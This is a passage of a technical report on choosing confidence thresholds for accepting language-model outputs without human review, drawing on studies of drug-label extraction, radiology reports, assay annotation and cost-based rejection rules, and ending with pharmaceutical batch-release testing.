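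### How much the study had to reject

Shrestha and Kim aimed directly at the accuracy of the accepted entities. They used half the entities to find the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{wrong entities scoring at least } t}{\text{all entities scoring at least } t} \le \alpha$$

and tested it on the other half. On the drug labels, a single threshold for all sections did nothing useful. With an accuracy target of 95%, it accepted everything, because 97.7% of the entities were already correct. With a target of 99%, it rejected everything, because no threshold was strict enough. Separate thresholds for each section gave a very different picture at the 95% target:

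| Section of the label | Entities | Sent to review | Accuracy of accepted entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% | 97.9% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% | 94.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% | 96.6% |
| Pediatric use | 1,954 | 100% | none accepted |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Geriatric use | 468 | 0% | 100% |

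The single threshold would have accepted all the entities about use in children, even though a quarter of them were wrong. This is a real example of the problem with groups A and B. The sections that needed the most review are also those where a mistake could easily hurt a patient, such as a list of drugs that must not be taken together.

The threshold for drug interactions was a confidence of about 0.99997, and about one entity in 19 above it was still wrong. GPT-4.1 was underconfident on the labels on average, but for drug interactions it was clearly overconfident at the very top of the scale, where an operator would most want to trust it.

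If the same proportions held for all 110,664 entities that had both a confidence score and a verdict, reviewers would check about 7,200 of them and find roughly 800 of the 2,557 errors. They would miss the other 1,750 or so, nearly all in the two largest sections, where everything was accepted. The error rate would fall from 2.3% to 1.7%. Every section can therefore meet a 95% target while most of the errors remain, and whether that target is strict enough depends on how much harm a wrong entry could do.

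On the X-ray reports, the trade-off was much worse:

| Accuracy target | GPT-4.1: accepted | GPT-4.1: accuracy of accepted | Llama: accepted | Llama: accuracy of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | none accepted | 0% | none accepted |
| 90% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| 85% | 58.3% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 84.9% |
| 80% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 99.8% | 84.9% |

With a 90% target, separate thresholds for each category rejected every uncertain observation from both models. They accepted almost all the observations that Llama marked as definitely present or definitely absent, but rejected more than half of those from GPT-4.1.

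Shrestha and Kim credit Llama's higher coverage to better calibration, which they say separates right answers from wrong ones. But that separation is discrimination, and a threshold chosen from graded examples depends on it rather than on calibration. Llama also made fewer mistakes to begin with. For 90% accuracy, its error rate had to fall from about 15%, and GPT-4.1's from about 20%.

Neither model reached the 90% target on the test half. One failed test does not disprove a guarantee about averages, but Shrestha and Kim's rule doesn't fully justify the guarantee they claim, because it takes the lowest threshold that meets the target on the held-out half without allowing for chance. Angelopoulos and Bates give a small correction for controlling an average error. With 1,000 examples and a tolerated error rate of 0.1, the operator aims for 0.0991 instead.

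That correction is valid only if a stricter threshold can never increase the error, but a stricter threshold can increase the share of wrong answers among those accepted. If the only wrong answer among ten has the second-highest score, accepting all ten gives an error rate of 10%, and accepting only the top five gives 20%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a different procedure, Learn then Test, for errors that can increase in this way. The X-ray results are better read as estimates from 100 reports than as guaranteed rates.

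### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that the new cases and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A threshold set on asthma drugs carries no guarantee for cancer drugs. The assumption can also fail later, when a regulator changes the format of its labels, a hospital hires radiologists who write differently, or the supplier updates the model.

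Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans. The operator sets its threshold on a sample that is half infants and half adults, but 95% of the real patients are adults, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the operator knows how the mix has changed, and the link between scan and disease is the same, they can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the adult examples.

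Gradual drift is harder to correct because nobody knows its size. An operator can give recent examples more weight, and the guarantee then becomes

$$P(\text{the set contains the correct label}) \ge 1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{w}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\tilde{w}_i$ is the weight on example $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ measures how much its source differs from the source of the new case, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If every $\epsilon_i$ is 0.05, a 90% guarantee drops to about 80%. Using only the newest examples reduces $\epsilon_i$ but leaves fewer examples for setting the threshold, so the result varies more.

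Software can catch documents that plainly don't belong. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, built such a check for a system that turns Japanese reports of side effects into English narratives. The check summarises each new document as a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state, measures the distance to the most similar training documents, and flags or discards the document if the distance is too great. They tested it by mixing in Wikipedia articles, fake case reports and other documents that didn't belong. But a check like this could easily miss a slow change in the mix of ordinary reports, because each report would still resemble the training documents.

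Hakim and colleagues also added a rule that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The software looks up drug names in the source and the output, and if a name appears in only one, it removes the case from the normal process for correction or further review. The rule can catch an invented drug name even if the model's confidence was high, though it doesn't recognise slightly misspelled names.

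### Labelling assay records

Reference labels can be unreliable even when people wrote them. PubChem, the largest public chemical database, has almost two million records of assays, which are experiments that measure what a substance does to a biological system. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) found that 36% of these records leave out the assay's format, such as whether it used living cells, purified molecules or a whole organism.

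The researchers, from AstraZeneca and Swedish universities, asked seven models to work out the format from the text of 1,097 records. They compared the answers with labels from ChEMBL, a manually curated database. Each model also quoted its evidence and rated its confidence as high, medium or low.

Overall, the models disagreed with ChEMBL on 2% to 5% of the records. They disagreed on at most about 5% of their high-confidence answers, so for at least one model, accepting only those answers would have removed few or none of the disagreements. Only two models used the medium rating, and on those answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with ChEMBL 33% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B 100% of the time. This suggests that a medium rating is a useful warning, but the figures can't come from many cases. Given the two models' overall disagreement rates, Claude can have used the rating on at most about 11%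 of the records, and GPT-OSS on at most about 4%.

A model that disagrees with ChEMBL is also not necessarily wrong. Another set of human labels, from the BioAssay Research Database (BARD), conflicts with ChEMBL on 24 of the 236 assays that have both. On 43 of the 1,097 records, most of the models disagreed with ChEMBL. BARD had labels for 29 of these, and 17 of those labels supported the models. Van Weesep and colleagues consider BARD more trustworthy because scientists involved in the original experiments reviewed its labels.

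A senior curator reviewed 17 of the 43 disputed records. The curator agreed with the models on six immediately and on six more after seeing their evidence, and found their answer plausible in another four. The curator changed their mind on some records because they had overlooked a rule that single-celled organisms count as organisms. This was one person's judgement, partly formed after reading the models' arguments. The curator did not review any records on which the models and ChEMBL agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed.

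In the remaining record, the models were wrong. The assay tested drugs on the malaria parasite, a single-celled organism, but four of the seven models labelled it "cell-based" with high confidence. Several of them quoted the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because the title called the assay "cell-based". A reviewer who checked only that the quotation was genuine would have missed the mistake.

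Low confidence was more informative. In a second task, the models had to identify the physical method used to detect the result, and the curator reviewed 11 disputed records. Six of them lacked the information needed to identify the method, and every valid model answer for those six came with a low confidence rating.

van Weesep and colleagues propose to sort the labels by confidence. The database would accept a high-confidence label if it matches BARD. If the two differ, a person would review the record along with the model's evidence. Low-confidence labels would go to curators with the model's reasoning. The proposal doesn't mention medium confidence, but the disagreement rates suggest that those labels should go to curators too. The researchers say that the scheme needs further verification, since the rates come from imperfect labels.

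The scheme is better suited to checking existing labels than to filling in missing ones. BARD covers about 1,000 assays, so nearly all of PubChem's records have no BARD label to compare with the model's. For the common formats, a conformal threshold could in principle replace that comparison, but a threshold calibrated on ChEMBL's labels would guarantee only agreement with ChEMBL. The rare formats have too few examples even for this. A separate 95% guarantee for each format needs at least 19 examples of that format, and the 1,097 records include only six tissue-based assays and two that used cell extracts.

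## Choosing the score above which an answer needs no review

The thresholds described so far were set to meet a predetermined accuracy target, such as 95%. An operator also needs a way to choose that target, and evidence that the accepted answers meet it. The study by Alves and Vermeersch, which compared the three scores discussed earlier, reports enough detail to work through both problems with actual figures.

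### The gated-automation study

Alves and Vermeersch had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, answer questions from two public datasets. Each SQuAD question comes with a passage that contains the answer. In TruthfulQA, the model picks from a list of options that includes common misconceptions. They used 74,873 graded answers to train confidence scores, 13,213 to tune them and 10,705 for the final test.

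Their main score comes from the probe mentioned earlier, which they call a confidence score head. Its input is the 2,304 activations from Gemma's final layer at the last token of the output. They chose the last token because only its activations can depend on the whole passage, question and answer. Training the head took less than two minutes once they had the activations.

Accepting every answer gives 81% accuracy. The table compares the head with rivals that don't need access to Gemma's internal state:

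| Score | AUROC | Coverage at 90% target | Coverage at 95% target | Coverage at 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score head | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Text classifier (XGBoost) | 0.80 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Text classifier (linear) | 0.80 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
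| Gemma as judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Like the head, the three text classifiers are trained on graded answers, but they take only the passage, the question and the answer as input, so an operator could use them with a closed model. Laya, the typed-decision model, is a separate model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. In the last row, Gemma rates each of its own answers in a second request. It used only 13 different values for all 10,705 answers, so there are few thresholds to choose from.

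The three text classifiers have the same AUROC, yet their coverage at the 95% target ranges from 9.0% to 22.7%. Laya's coverage is respectable at the 90% target and almost zero at 95%. A made-up example shows how AUROC can miss such differences. Suppose a score ranks 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and puts ten wrong answers at the top, then all 800 right ones, then the other 190 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.95, which would normally count as excellent. But no threshold reaches 99% accuracy, because the best one accepts the ten wrong answers along with the 800 right ones, for an accuracy of 98.8%. Without those ten mistakes at the top, the operator could automate all 800.

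At the 95% target, the wrong answers that the head accepts make up about 3% of all answers. Gemma gets 19% of all answers wrong, so roughly five-sixths of its mistakes go to reviewers. Of the answers they review, 43% are wrong.

Only 164 of the test answers came from TruthfulQA. On these, the head had an AUROC of 0.62 and Gemma's own judgement had one of 0.66, but the sample is too small to show which is better. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the head can recognise a misconception.

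### Deriving the threshold from costs

An accuracy target is an average, so very reliable answers can make up for doubtful ones. Of every 1,000 answers, the head accepts 382 at the 97% target. Lowering the target to 95% adds 239 answers, and the published figures imply that about 92% of these are right. Lowering it again to 90% adds another 234, of which only about 77% are right. An operator who sees "90% accurate" may not realise that the answers added last are so much less reliable than the average.

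Whether those extra answers are worth accepting depends on what an error costs. Let $R$ be the cost of reviewing one answer, $L$ the cost of an error that nobody catches, and $p$ the probability that the answer is right. Accepting the answer costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Reviewing it costs $R$, if the reviewer corrects every error. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)L < R, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{L}$$

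If a review costs 5 and an error costs 500, the threshold is $1 - 5/500 = 0.99$. At that score, accepting an answer without review costs 1% of 500 on average, which equals the cost of a review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the operator can set it by deciding how many reviews they would pay for to prevent one error (here, 100), without putting a price on the harm directly.

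This is a form of Chow's rule, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual version for classifiers, in which an error costs 1 and declining to answer costs $c$, which corresponds to $R/L$ here. The best policy is to decline whenever the most likely label has a probability of $1-c$ or less. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also covers cases where some mistakes are worse than others, such as when omitting a real drug interaction is worse than listing one that doesn't exist. The system then picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and declines if that loss is greater than the cost of declining.

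Applying these costs to the head's results shows how much the right target can vary. The table gives the total cost of handling 1,000 answers when a review costs 5 and reviewers catch everything:

| Policy | Error costs 20 | Error costs 50 | Error costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 3,800 | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| 90% target | 2,440 | 5,000 | 43,480 |
| 95% target | 2,520 | 3,450 | 17,420 |
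| 97% target | 3,320 | 3,660 | 8,820 |
| Review everything | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

When an error costs 50, Chow's threshold is 0.9, and the 95% target is the cheapest of the five policies. It accepts the group of answers that is 92% right and sends the group that is 77% right to review. When an error costs 20, the threshold drops to 0.75, and the 77% group is also worth accepting. When an error costs 500, reviewing everything is cheapest, even though the head could automate 62% of the work at 95% accuracy. A stricter threshold might still save money by accepting only a small group of answers that is more than 99% accurate, but Alves and Vermeersch report no results above 97%.

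### When reviewers miss errors

Reviewers don't catch everything. If they miss a share $m$ of the errors, a review costs $R$ plus an average of $m(1-p)L$ for the mistakes that get through. Accepting is then cheaper when

$$(1-p)L < R + m(1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{(1-m)L}$$

With the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.98 if reviewers miss half the errors, and to 0.90 if they miss nine-tenths. The worse the reviewers are, the more answers the rule accepts without review, because a poor review catches fewer errors. For example, accepting an answer with a 98.5% chance of being right costs 7.5 on average. Reviewing it costs 5 if the review is perfect, but an average of 8.75, including the errors missed, if reviewers miss half the errors.

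The lower threshold doesn't make the work safer. In this example, even the cheapest option now costs more. An organisation whose reviewers miss half the errors would often do better to improve the reviews than to drop them. The rule also doesn't determine whether the remaining error rate is acceptable. If a regulator or a professional duty sets a maximum error rate, the operator has to stay within it, even when a lower threshold would cost less.

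A reviewer can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If this happens to 1% of right answers and the reviewer catches every error, the threshold in the example falls from 0.99 to about 0.98, because each review at that threshold costs 5 in time and, on average, almost another 5 from right answers made wrong.

### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

Chow's rule uses the true probability that an answer is right, but a confidence score only estimates it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, though they usually aren't. It also cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different classes, much as Shrestha and Kim later did for the sections of a drug label.

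If answers with a score of 0.99 are right only 95% of the time, accepting one without review costs 25 on average, five times the cost of reviewing it. Scores were off by this much for the highest-scoring drug interactions in the label study.

Scores that are too low waste money on unnecessary review. The confidence score head was underconfident, partly because its training gave less weight to correct answers. A threshold of 0.53 was enough for 95% accuracy, so an operator who read the scores as probabilities of being correct and set the threshold at 0.95 would have sent many correct answers to reviewers.

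Alves and Vermeersch corrected the scores with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to graded answers:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The head's expected calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and its AUROC stayed the same.

A small average error doesn't show that answers scored 0.99 are correct 99% of the time. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on. If the threshold is 0.8, the rule treats answers with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same. Calibration therefore matters most close to the threshold. In high-stakes work, errors there are the rarest and hardest to count. If answers have a 99% chance of being correct, a group of 500 contains five errors on average, but it could easily contain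 two or eight by chance.

### Telling the model what an error costs

An operator could also state in the request how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and let the model decide whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this for tests of language models. Most such tests encourage guessing, as the usual training reward does, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

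The proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right should answer when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t$$

The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The preprint prints 2 for the middle one, but its own formula gives 3.)

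This is Chow's rule with "I don't know" in place of sending the answer to a reviewer. Compared with a review, accepting a right answer saves $R$, and accepting a wrong one costs an extra $L - R$. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 500, accepting a wrong answer loses 99 times as much as accepting a right one saves, which matches the penalty for a target of 0.99. According to the preprint, the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm in the real world, but this is impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the application. An operator with one application and a rough idea of its costs can set the penalty this way more easily.

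Models don't yet follow such instructions well enough for the instructions to replace a threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated target rose. But at the targets equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made it worthwhile to answer only above 90% confidence.

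Every model scored higher at every penalty when it wrote two answers, checked whether they were consistent and abstained if they weren't. In the ordinary version of the test, which stated no penalty, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would have a reason to leave it out. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so their results are not a ranking of the four models.

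*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also states the rewards in the prompt, and adds principles that encourage humility. It too starts from the observation that models often answer when they are uncertain. For now, a stated penalty may reduce bad answers, but the operator still needs to set a threshold outside the model and test the answers that pass it.

### Proving that the target is met

Suppose that an operator grades $n$ accepted answers and finds $k$ errors. The observed error rate, $k/n$, may be lower than the true rate by luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this. It is the error rate $U$ at which finding $k$ errors or fewer would have a probability of only $\delta$:

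$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no higher than $U$, meaning that an operator who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time.

If there are no errors at all, the formula reduces to $(1-U)^n = 0.05$. For small error rates this gives the rule of three:

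$$U \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To claim an error rate below 0.1%, the operator therefore needs about 3,000 graded answers without a single error. Every error found makes the test longer:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show under 5% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the same arithmetic in 2016 to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as human drivers.

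A system that only just meets its target will usually fail such a test. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. For a 95% chance, the true rate would have to be below 0.002%. An operator can plan a test that allows a few errors, but it requires grading more cases.

All 3,000 cases must also be accepted answers, so at 20% coverage the model has to process about 15,000 cases to produce them. The grading must be more accurate than the system it tests. A grader who wrongly passes some bad answers can make a failing system look perfect, and wrongly failing just one good answer in 500 would add about six false errors in 3,000. Reference labels with the error rates seen in the drug-label and assay studies could not support a claimed error rate of 0.1%.

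In the gated-automation result, the head accepted about 6,650 answers at the 95% target, and about 330 of them were wrong. Even if these had been fresh cases, the bound would only have supported a claim of less than about 5.5% errors. To support a claim of less than 5%, the operator would need a slightly stricter threshold, which would slightly reduce coverage. Alves and Vermeersch say that they offer no guarantee of this kind.

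### Why the threshold needs fresh cases

The bound assumes that the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the test cases. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result is partly selecting for luck. If each of 20 thresholds misses the target but has a 5% chance of passing anyway, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Real thresholds share most of their cases, which lowers this chance but still leaves it above 5%.

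Alves and Vermeersch checked for the problem by dividing their test answers into ten parts, choosing each threshold on nine parts and trying it on the tenth. The head still met every target, with almost the same coverage. But the linear text classifier's threshold for 97% accuracy gave only 94.2% on new answers, nearly twice the intended error rate. On the full test set, the classifier had accepted only about 300 answers at that target, nine of them wrong, and a result based on so few errors can easily change with a new sample.

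Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built the Clopper–Pearson bound into the choice of threshold. In their system, one language model judges whether another's answer to a factual question is right:

1. The judge gives a verdict of true or false from its own knowledge. The system measures the entropy of the probabilities it gives to the two verdicts, and accepts the verdict if the entropy is below a first threshold.
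2. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if its entropy is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still uncertain, the system abstains and leaves the case for a person.

The researchers used 2,000 questions from each of four sets, answers from two models, and judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They split the questions randomly in half 100 times, each time choosing the pair of thresholds on one half and testing it on the other. The average error rate across the splits stayed at or below the target in every combination. This is encouraging, but the guarantee is about how often an individual calibration misses its target, which an average can't show.

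Few verdicts could be automated when high accuracy was required. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the strongest judge accepted between 81% and 100% of its verdicts on one model's answers. When the permitted rate was 5%, no judge accepted more than 21% of its verdicts on any set, and many accepted none.

The second step greatly increased coverage, for example from 5% to 74% for one judge on HotpotQA at a permitted error rate of 20%. Badshah and colleagues credit the web results, and asking the judge to check its own verdict raised coverage only to 7%. But according to their table, the second prompt raised it to 57% even with the evidence left blank. About three-quarters of the gain on those questions therefore came without any evidence, perhaps because the different wording changed how the judge assigned its probabilities.

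Their guarantee holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but they searched through as many as a million pairs. They also tested a correction that divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With this correction, at a permitted error rate of 10%, coverage fell from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA. The correction is stricter than necessary, since neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. An operator can avoid the correction by choosing a threshold on one set of graded cases and then testing only that threshold, once, on another set.

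If the system fails the test, the operator can't adjust the threshold and test it again on the same cases, because those cases would have helped to choose the new threshold. Each new attempt needs either new cases or a statistical correction for the number of attempts.

A threshold that passes the test may fail later if the inputs change. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, when fewer than half of the pages returned were the same, and the error rates stayed below the targets. But when Alves and Vermeersch moved to unfamiliar questions and left the head's threshold at 0.5, the accuracy of its accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. They recommend that people keep reviewing a share of the high-confidence answers. By the rule of three, a random sample of 300 accepted answers with no errors supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and the operator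 can repeat this check every month.

### The people who review the rest

The final error rate also depends on how many errors the reviewers miss. At the head's 95% target, about 31 errors per 1,000 answers pass without review and about 160 go to the queue. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in the queue, another 32 get through, for a total of 63. If they checked every answer and missed the same share, about 38 would get through.

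People tend to miss errors when they rely too much on the system they are checking. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 404 participants, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

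Participants who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw no expression of doubt. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less likely to accept its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal expressions of doubt had a similar but weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers added expressions of doubt to right and wrong answers alike, so the doubt didn't show which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making people more sceptical of an unreliable system. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same wording might lead reviewers to reject more correct answers. The participants could also look things up, and they weren't professionals working through a long queue.

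Numerical scores can also help. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people classified text and answered questions more accurately when they could see the system's confidence. In another, by Radensky and colleagues, accurate signals of confidence in music recommendations increased trust the most without encouraging over-reliance, though people might still rely on the system too little. But people, including experts, often misread probabilities, and showing explanations has sometimes made over-reliance worse. If an operator shows reviewers a score, it should at least have passed a calibration check on the same kind of work, because a model's self-reported confidence of 98% could persuade a reviewer to approve errors that the gate had sent for review.

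None of these experiments measures $m$, the share of errors that trained reviewers miss, in a queue like this one, so the operator has to estimate it. The operator can add answers already known to be wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approve 40 out of 200, $m$ is about 20%, and by the Clopper–Pearson bound it could be as high as 25%. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones, because reviewers will spot an absurd answer more easily than a plausible one with a genuine quotation attached, like the "cell-based" label on the malaria assay.

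## What a drug quality test must get right

The cost formula above assigns a single value to an uncaught error, but drug manufacturers face two kinds of error with different consequences. They make medicines in batches, often of many thousands of tablets or vials, and make one decision about whether to sell each batch. Releasing a defective batch is a false acceptance, which can harm patients. Stopping a good batch is a false rejection, which wastes medicine or delays it.

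### Testing and releasing a batch

A laboratory tests a sample from the batch against a written specification, which lists the tests and the results allowed. The main tests are:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the product contains the right drug |
| Content, or assay | How much of the active ingredient it contains |
| Impurities | How much it contains of substances that shouldn't be there |
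| Dissolution | How quickly a tablet or capsule releases its ingredient in liquid |
| Sterility | Whether microbes are present in products such as injections |

A content specification might allow 90% to 110% of the amount on the label. US rules require manufacturers to reject finished products that fail their specifications, according to *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator. The manufacturer's quality unit decides whether to release or reject the product. In the European Union, a named individual called the Qualified Person has to certify each batch.

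Even a perfect measurement can miss a defect that isn't in the sample. A sterility test uses up the containers it examines, so a laboratory can test only a few. If 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, all 20 will be sterile 82% of the time. Manufacturers therefore also depend on controls during production, and the quality unit reviews the manufacturing records as well as the laboratory results.

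Laboratories usually measure a drug's content and impurities with a high-performance liquid chromatograph (HPLC), which separates the substances in a dissolved sample so that a detector can measure each one. A language model wouldn't make these measurements, but it might work on the records around them by looking for missing signatures and wrong calculations, suggesting causes for an unexpected result, or drafting the report of an investigation. Mistakes in this work can matter as much as a faulty instrument. If the instrument correctly measures 89.5% and the model copies it as 98.5%, a failing batch appears to pass.

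### When a result falls outside the limits

A failing result starts an investigation, but it doesn't automatically mean the batch is rejected. In the first phase, a supervisor checks the analyst's method, the raw data, the calculations, the instruments and the reference materials. If the laboratory has kept the test solutions, it can test a suspected cause, for example by injecting the same solution into the instrument again. FDA allows the laboratory to set the result aside only if it has clear evidence of a laboratory error.

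If the laboratory finds no testing error that explains a failed result, the quality unit starts a second phase, which reviews how the manufacturer made the batch and often includes more testing. The laboratory can retest the original sample or sometimes collect a new one. A written procedure must set the maximum number of retests in advance, because inspectors have found firms that kept testing until a result passed and then ignored the failures, which FDA calls "testing into compliance". If a defective batch has a 10% chance of passing any one test, a firm that runs seven has a 52% chance of at least one pass. An operator who tries many confidence thresholds and keeps the best result makes the same mistake.

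Averages can also hide a failure. The guidance gives two examples with a lower limit of 90%. In the first, an initial result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%. This meets the limit, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. In the second, results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the measurements may be unreliable. The quality unit therefore has to look at the individual results.

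If an investigation finds a laboratory error, the retest replaces the original result. If it confirms the failure, the manufacturer should reject the batch and check whether other batches have the same problem. If it does neither, the decision is harder. In FDA's example, the first result is 89.5% and seven retests are between 98.8% and 99.1%. Nobody finds a laboratory error, but production was normal and all the other tests are consistent with the retests. The quality unit might reasonably release this batch, though FDA advises it to err on the side of caution.

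These cases would be a hard test for a language model. A model asked to explain a failing result could easily invent a plausible dilution error, and a reviewer who accepted the explanation would discard a correct warning about the drug. Inconclusive cases also have no reference answer, so it is unclear how to grade the model's conclusions.

### What accuracy means for a test method

Before a laboratory uses a test method to release medicines, the manufacturer has to validate the method by showing that it is fit for its purpose. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) is the European edition of a guideline that drug regulators in many countries share. It defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the accepted true value, whereas this report has so far used the word to mean the share of correct outputs.

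One way to show accuracy is to add known amounts of a drug to the other ingredients and see how much the method finds:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{amount measured}}{\text{amount added}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a chemist adds 80, 100 and 120 milligrams, and the method measures 79.2, 99.5 and 119.4. The recoveries are 99.0%, 99.5% and 99.5%, with a mean of 99.3%. A real study would repeat each measurement, typically three times at each of three levels, and report a confidence interval.

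The guideline treats precision, the closeness of repeated measurements to each other, separately from accuracy. A method that always reads 5% too high is precise but inaccurate. To measure precision, the laboratory repeats the test at least nine times across the range of the method, or six times at the expected concentration, and also checks how results vary between days, analysts and instruments. In comments that the European Medicines Agency published during the guideline's revision, Andrea Gaggioli of Italy's national health institute asked to rename "accuracy" as "trueness", so that "accuracy" could cover both properties.

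The evidence needed depends on the test. A test of content needs evidence of accuracy and precision. An identity test normally needs only evidence of specificity, which in this guideline means that the method responds to the intended substance and not to others like it. (Studies of screening devices use "specificity" for something else, the share of good medicines that pass.)

A validated method still has no single rate of wrong pass-or-fail decisions. Suppose that a method is right on average, that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the specification has a lower limit $L$. The chance that a sample with a true content $\mu$ meets that limit is

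$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - L}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With a limit of 90% and a standard deviation of 1 point, a sample that truly contains 89% will pass 16% of the time, and one that contains 88% will pass 2% of the time. A sample that contains 85% has almost no chance. The error rate on real batches therefore depends on how many of them are close to the limit.

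This may be one reason why neither guideline sets a minimum percentage of correct pass-or-fail decisions. FDA says only that laboratory error should be "relatively rare". Under Q2(R2), a manufacturer can measure the accuracy of a method that sorts samples into categories by the share it misclassifies, but must choose and justify the acceptable value and write down its criteria before the study begins. Pharmacopoeias, the official books of drug standards, set limits for the products, such as the permitted range of content for each medicine. FDA cites the principle in the United States Pharmacopeia that a medicine should meet its standard whenever anyone applies the official test.

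A language model that sorted batch records into "pass" and "fail" would most resemble these classification methods. Under Q2(R2), the manufacturer should validate such methods on independent samples, using a reference method that performs at least as well as the new one. For batch records, the reference method would be human review, so the manufacturer would first have to measure how many defects the reviewers miss.

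### Ten thousand batches

To see why overall accuracy is a poor target for release decisions, suppose that a manufacturer makes 10,000 batches, of which 100 are defective. A system that passes everything is right 99% of the time and catches nothing. The table compares it with three systems that each wrongly fail 5% of the good batches:

| System | Defective batches released | Good batches stopped | Accuracy over all batches |
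|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Catches 85% of defects | 15 | 495 | 94.9% |
| Catches 99% of defects | 1 | 495 | 95.0% |
| Catches 99.9% of defects | 0.1 | 495 | 95.0% |

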